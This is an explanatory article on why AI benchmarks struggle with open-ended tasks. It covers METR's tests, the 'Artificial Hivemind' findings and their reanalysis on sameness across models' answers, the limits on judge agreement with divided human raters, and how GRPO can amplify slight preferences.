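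One possible reason for the gap is that an open-ended task leaves the model to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had completed before. On a more open-ended research task, though, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. When code has to pass a set of tests, whoever wrote the tests has already chosen the measure of success.

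Training probably contributes too, since developers can automatically reward correct answers in mathematics and code. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in those two areas, but cautioned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

But some of the gap may come from the scoring. A program that passes its tests gets full marks even if an experienced engineer would refuse to use it, whereas METR's staff could reject a test design for any reason. If engineers judged the code as strictly as METR judged the designs, the models might score lower on coding. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

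### Good answers that are all alike

Answers to an open-ended question can each be good even if together they are repetitive. Suppose ten people ask each of two models for a metaphor about time, and a judge grades every answer out of five.

| What the metaphor compares time to | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 8 | 2 |
| A thief | 1 | 2 |
| A candle | 1 | 2 |
| A glacier | 0 | 2 |
| A train | 0 | 2 |
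| Average grade | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Effective number of ideas | 1.9 | 5.0 |

The last row measures variety. If $p_i$ is the share of answers that use idea $i$, the effective number of ideas is

$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Five equally common ideas give a score of 5. Model A uses three ideas, but it uses one so often that its answers are about as varied as an even split between two. A benchmark that grades answers one at a time would still rank Model A first. That ranking probably suits someone who needs a single metaphor, but it would not suit a teacher who receives all ten as homework.

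In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in real requests. They had GPT-4o sort short English requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations by whether they had one valid answer or several. About 26,000 had several and fewer than 9,000 had one, so most of what people ask seems to be open-ended.

From 100 of the open-ended requests, the researchers collected 50 answers each from 25 models. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies,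 shared several phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case.

These similarities are partly due to the shared request, since any two answers to the same request have a topic and much of their vocabulary in common. Answers to different requests had a similarity of only about 0.1. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original study's models and measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so an average of 0.71 between two models is weak evidence that they had the same ideas.

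Some similarity remained unexplained after the reanalysis. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. The share was two to three times as high in the original study, where pairs could have the same idea or different ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, 50 from each. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Among the answers that used a single metaphor, the effective number of ideas was 1.86, about the same as for Model A in the made-up example. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so these figures overstate the problem.

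Nobody knows whether people would do better. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a crowd of human writers might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers, so they didn't use the data. The 2024 ChangeMyView study also lacked a human baseline.

Changing the prompt makes answers more varied, at least by some measures. In one version, Schaeffer and colleagues told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Among answers that a model could sort by idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance, and the share of answers that didn't fit any idea roughly doubled. The researchers didn't check whether the new metaphors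 were good.

Sameness also limits how much a developer can gain by generating many drafts and keeping the best. If 16 drafts of a reply to a ChangeMyView post all make the same objection, choosing among them can improve the wording but not the objection. Adding drafts from other companies' models may not help much if those models produce similar ideas.

### When people prefer different answers

Jiang and colleagues also tested how well models grade answers that people disagree about. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared the average human rating with scores from four model judges, six preference models and 56 ordinary language models. The models' scores tracked the human ratings fairly well overall, but less well for answers of similar quality and for those that divided the raters.

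Some of this decline would happen with a perfect judge. When several answers are about equally good, most of the remaining difference between their average ratings comes from who happened to rate them. If individual ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of $\tau$, the highest correlation a judge can expect with an average of 25 ratings is

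$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/25}}$$

With $\sigma$ = 1.25 and $\tau$ = 0.5, the limit is 0.89. If the researchers select answers of more similar quality, so that $\tau$ is 0.25, the limit falls to 0.71. Greater disagreement among raters also lowers the limit, because it raises $\sigma$. There were also few of the most divisive answers, from 15 to 120 depending on the cut-off. A fairer test would be to set aside one person's ratings and check how well they match the average of the other 24 on the same answers. If that person's agreement fell as much as the models' did, the drop wouldn't be specific to the models.

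Jiang and colleagues worry that a preference model may give quite different scores to answers that people like equally, and that training will then favour one of them. The training method GRPO could make this worse, because it measures each attempt's score against the mean and spread of scores in its group. Suppose a model writes 16 metaphors about time, eight with a river and eight with a thief, and the preference model scores them 0.80 and 0.78. The mean is 0.79 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so each river metaphor gets an advantage of 1 and each thief metaphor gets −1. Eight right and eight wrong answers to an arithmetic problem would get the same advantages. A preference too slight for any reader to notice could therefore push the model towards river metaphors as strongly as training on arithmetic would push it towards correct answers.
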